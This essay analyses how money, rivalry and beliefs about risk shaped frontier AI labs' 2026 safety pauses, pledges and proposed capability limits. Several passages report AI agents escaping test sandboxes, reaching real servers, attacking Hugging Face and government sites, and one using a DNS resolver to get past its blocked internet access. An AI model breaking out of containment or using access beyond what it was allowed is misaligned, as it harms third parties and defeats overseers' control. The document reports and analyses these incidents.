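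On OpenRouter, the typical frontier model lost half its market share within twelve weeks. Suppose a lab replaces its best model every twelve weeks and each new model wins back the lost share. If the lab delays a new model by four weeks, it earns half as much in those weeks as it would have with that model on sale. A lab that would otherwise have earned $1.3 billion a week, about Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, would lose $2.6 billion. In the following year, an average of about $5.4 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due every four weeks. The real loss would be smaller because OpenRouter's customers switch models faster than large companies do.

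The pressure also depends on rivals. If customers had no alternative, they would wait, and the lab would collect most of the money later.

If the need for capital determines what labs do about safety, we would expect pauses to be short and not to affect the products that bring in money. We would also expect the labs with the highest costs relative to their revenue to be the least willing to pause at all.

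### What money can do for safety

Capital also pays for precautions. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company said it would not bill customers for this. Monitoring an entire $1.4 billion training run would cost about $280 million, roughly 35 times what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2017.

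But a lab that small would not have needed the system, because it had no models that could break out of a test environment. Part of what frontier labs spend on safety only offsets risks created by their own scale. The stronger case for capital is that some safety research has to use the most capable models, and a lab that can't afford to build them needs one that can to be willing to give it access.

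A leading lab may also influence its rivals. In 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, hoped competitors would adopt something similar, according to Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a Time article. Many did, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But governments had also been asking for them. Most of the commitments are voluntary, and the count doesn't measure whether companies follow them.

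Anthropic has also tried to influence the law. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Dario Amodei supported mandatory safety testing for all capable AI systems, including open-weight ones, and denied ever having sought a ban on open-weight models. His company had just declined to sign an industry letter, backed by Nvidia, that urged policymakers not to restrict such models. Nvidia still bought Anthropic stock in November, so in this case the lab could publicly disagree with a supplier without losing the supplier's investment. The position also suits Anthropic commercially, because testing requirements would burden competitors that give their models away.

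### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the demanding promise that if a "value-aligned" and safety-conscious rival got close to AGI first, OpenAI would help it instead of competing with it. The Charter said OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions.

As far as outsiders know, OpenAI has never acted on the promise in its Charter, though by its leaders' own account the time to consider it has come. Altman called AGI "very close" in July 2026. If he was right, a lab at a similar level to OpenAI would have a good chance of building AGI within two years, which is the Charter's typical condition. Anthropic was at a similar level or ahead. In Anthropic's own comparison that November, its best model completed about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as GPT-6 Astra.

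OpenAI can still answer that Anthropic isn't clearly ahead or doesn't have the right values. The Charter leaves both judgments to OpenAI, so it would be hard to show that the company has broken its word.

The promise has become more expensive to keep. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a cloud bill of a few million dollars a year, and it could have joined another project without owing anyone much. By late 2026 it had signed computing contracts worth roughly $730 billion, and investors had bought shares in a company that was trying to win. If it stopped competing, it would still owe most of the contract money and would have little to sell.

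### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic originally committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals were doing. It dropped that commitment from its policy in February 2026. Kaplan called the change a pragmatic response to new realities and denied that the company was giving in to market incentives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

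The timing gives the critics some support. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, and a policy that could halt a company's growth is awkward for investors who are paying for that growth. But after raising that much, Anthropic was in no danger of failing to pay its bills. Investors' formal power over the company was also shrinking, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in February. If money influenced the decision, it was probably because of the sums Anthropic expected to need later, not because shareholders gave instructions.

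Anthropic did slow down afterward, on terms it chose. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking tasks, and called for a global pause in AI development (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August it said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a report it had published (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

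Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had nevertheless halted some training by early September. It had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models got out of the test environment and reached real servers. An outside partner had set up the network barriers incorrectly. One incident involved malicious software uploaded to a public library of Python code. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and stopped nonessential training.

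So a lab can pause without having promised to. The promise would have mattered in a harder case, where the training at risk was essential to the business. Anthropic's management is now freer to continue training in such a case.

Anthropic gave buyers of its stock a mixed message about safety and profit. The cover of its prospectus sets out its balancing duty as a public benefit corporation, so buyers have notice that the company may give up profit for its mission. Yet Mowshowitz, who read the whole document, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic would host outside evaluators on its own initiative but would carry out the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry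 did. A company about to sell more than $80 billion of stock had good reason to reassure buyers that it wouldn't slow down alone.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and September

OpenAI stopped training its newest models for two weeks in late July 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On August 7, it slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. On August 18, the company described its new safeguards and said it had "incurred great cost". Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at that point. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

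The new safeguards failed that same month. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found during an information-search task that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It used the resolver to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped training again and said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system to look for others. OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one.

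OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company confirmed this publicly on October 23 and said that it had tightened security and barred internet access (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, but its compute budget suggests an upper limit. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half went to research and development, as in 2025, 11 days of that spending would come to about $750 million, roughly one week's revenue. The pause covered only the most capable models, so the true cost was probably well below that unless the abandoned run was very large. ChatGPT and the API kept running, so OpenAI lost no sales directly.

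The pause may also have come at a convenient time. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was already on sale and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity. A lab in that position can use some of the chips freed from training to serve paying customers.

Both pauses were short and left the products running, as the argument from fixed bills predicts. But OpenAI appears to have stopped more of its training than Anthropic did, and the argument predicts the reverse. OpenAI depended on investors for some of its current bills and was having trouble raising money that September, while Anthropic's customers were covering its compute costs.

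OpenAI had more to answer for, which could explain the difference. Thousands of its agents had escaped in July, and it had since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. Another attack could also have hurt OpenAI's chances of a stock listing, in which case pausing was the financially sensible choice.

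### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In September Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Jakub Pachocki, his chief scientist, said he hoped the industry would slow down, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. On November 30 Altman and Brockman published a proposal for labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Altman and Brockman cited the September pause as a reason for shared rules, because a cautious lab that acts alone falls behind.

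They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity comes directly from the loss L in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^L

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so its uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

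Labs would have to agree on a standard text and unit before they could compare scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other divides it into 200 tokens, its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. The second model looks much weaker even though it isn't. Measuring loss per character would fix this.

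A harder problem is that perplexity mainly reflects pre-training. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a dangerous model.

Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where to set it, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In an earlier post, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI had likewise wanted people around the world to decide the bounds democratically, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a way for them to do so.

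Governments could provide the enforcement the agreement lacks, and Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards. But President Trump said that same month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Without government enforcement, the agreement would depend on promises from companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills to pay.

A shared limit would affect the labs' finances very differently from a pause by one lab. No lab would lose customers to a rival with a better model, and the leaders could stop increasing their training spending, at least until cheaper followers caught up. Altman and Brockman praise competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* because it drives progress and helps prevent concentrated power, but the rule they propose would restrain competition where it is most intense.

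### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company has weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for rules that serve its own interests and used "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". In its announcement, the center cited the policy change in February and said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

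*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for his work on contracts. Nate Soares, whose institute has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

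Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement publicly. It had replied to a similar charge in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

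Two current employees publicly backed some of what Coxon said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Fortune (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

If the signatories are right about the branding, the need for capital also gives Anthropic a reason to protect its reputation for safety, because that reputation helps it raise money. How much this incentive improves safety depends on whether investors can tell a safe lab from one that only looks safe. They can read a published policy, but they can't easily check whether the company tested a model for long enough, so the incentive is strongest for precautions that outsiders can see.

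### Money, rivals and beliefs about risk

At least three explanations fit each of the decisions so far.

| Decision | If money drove it | If competition drove it | If beliefs about risk drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not used its promise to assist a rival | It couldn't pay its computing contracts | It wants to be first | It doubts that any rival would be safer |
| Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause | Its future bills made a long pause unaffordable | A lone pause would give rivals the lead | It concluded that a lone pause wouldn't make anyone safer |
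| OpenAI paused training twice | Another attack could spoil its listing | With Astra finished or on sale, it could spare the time | The escapes convinced it that its controls were inadequate |
| OpenAI proposed shared limits | Level training costs would help its profits | Rivals would have to slow down too | Its leaders fear losing control of superintelligence |

The companies' stated reasons can't show whether the need for capital affected their decisions, because a lab under financial pressure would have a strong incentive to present its decision as a judgment about safety. More cases of the same kind wouldn't settle the question either, because the labs' costs, the strength of their rivals and the evidence of danger all grew at the same time in 2026, and a change in behavior could be a response to any of them.

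The effects of money and competition are especially hard to separate because each strengthens the other. If a lab delays a release, rivals can take its customers, and because its bills are fixed, the lost revenue leaves it short of cash. Removing either money or competition would relieve much of the pressure, so an observer could mistake either one for the whole cause.

Money can also affect what people believe. Many employees own stock worth a great deal, which may make arguments for continuing to build AI seem more persuasive. But people can also hold such views sincerely. Hubinger thinks AI could well kill everyone and still works at a frontier lab. If a lab's leaders believe the world is safer with them at the frontier, they would keep building even if compute were free.

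A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack started a broader shift in how the labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The timing of OpenAI's pauses fits this account, since they followed escapes rather than funding rounds. Beliefs about safety therefore explain when OpenAI paused better than they explain how soon it resumed.

Comparing labs that face the same rivals but pay for compute in different ways would be a better test. Meta has also reported models getting out of their test environments, and it can cover its costs with advertising revenue. If Meta and Google DeepMind regularly paused for longer than OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents of similar severity, financial pressure would be the likely reason. If all four paused for similarly short periods, competition or shared beliefs would explain more. To draw a conclusion,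 researchers would need many incidents and consistent records of how long each lab delayed releases and how much compute it gave to safety work.

The most informative case would be a lab having to keep its main product off the market for months for safety reasons. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted two weeks or less and left its products on sale, so they are weak evidence about what it would do in that case.
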